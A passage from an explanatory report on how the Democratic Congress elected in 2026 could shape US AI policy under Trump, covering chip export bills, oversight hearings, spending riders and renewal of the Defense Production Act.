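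Regulatory capture can make a policy more durable because powerful companies tend to defend rules that help them. Foster described this feedback in the cannabis industry. A law that protected the leading AI developers from competition might survive for decades, so its survival would be poor evidence that it made AI safer.

### What the midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November 2026, flipping at least seven Senate seats. From January 2027 they will choose committee chairs, set the agenda and control subpoenas. With 56 senators, they will still need four Republicans to end a filibuster and pass most laws. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, according to Akin's *A Political Shakeup* (2026), so they would need 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives.

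The result made federal preemption of state AI laws less likely, because Democrats generally want federal rules to be a minimum that states can exceed. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* adds that Democrats disagree among themselves about licensing, liability and taxation. Some want NIST to write safety standards, while others want AI companies to hold a federal charter, as banks do. Party leaders also have not settled who will handle AI, and some incoming committee leaders oppose a special House panel because it would take work from them.

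The outgoing Congress sits until January and has shown it can pass bipartisan laws. On 3 December Trump signed one that speeds up permits for pipelines and other energy projects, according to House Committee on Energy and Commerce's *Chairman Guthrie Celebrates the Signing of Bipartisan Permitting Reform* (2026). Frontier AI legislation has moved more slowly. Obernolte had hoped for a hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a combined AI package ready for a vote in December. On 4 December AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reported that lawmakers still had no clear consensus on what a final bill should contain.

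Chip exports are the most likely subject of an early AI law. A spying scandal at Nvidia turned members of both parties against the way the Commerce Department had licensed sales to China, and in early December lawmakers were negotiating to add restrictions to the annual defence bill. House leaders of both parties support this. One proposal, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China, as well as remote access to them. The president would lose the kind of discretion Trump used in December 2025, when he agreed to let Nvidia sell H200 chips to China.

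### What Congress can do before 2029

Trump remains president until January 2029. He has said he will become "Mr. Veto" but would probably make deals at some point, according to NPR's *Democrats win full control of Congress* (2026). Congress cannot stop him from signing an order, and it has no practical way to block an export-control letter before it takes effect. It also cannot make the Commerce Department enforce a rule that the department has decided to ignore.

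Congress can investigate without the president's signature. Committees can demand the secret framework for model reviews, question officials about the Anthropic designation and ask companies what they privately agreed to. House Democratic leaders have already asked five frontier developers to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours. The companies may find it prudent to comply, as they did when the White House asked to see their models. But if the administration refuses to hand over documents, a court fight could last for much of Trump's remaining term.

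Democrats could also use the Senate's power over appointments. If Lutnick left, his permanent successor would need at least a few Democratic votes, and senators could ask for published criteria for export-control letters before voting to confirm. Trump could respond by leaving an acting secretary in place.

Spending bills may offer the best chance to limit executive AI policy, because Trump needs them too. Since December 2014 Congress has repeatedly barred the Justice Department from spending money to interfere with state medical cannabis laws. A similar clause could stop the Commerce Department from withholding broadband money over state AI laws. Congress would have to renew the clause with each budget. Trump could veto the bill containing it, but he would also be rejecting all the other funding in the bill.

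Congress has similar leverage over the Defense Production Act, because presidents want to keep the power it gives them and most of the act expires on 11 December 2026 unless Congress extends it again. A longer renewal could state whether section 705 covers reports from AI developers, what the reports must contain and who may see them. If Trump signed a renewal that required these reports, the next president could not cancel the requirement on the first day in office, though officials could still neglect to collect the reports.
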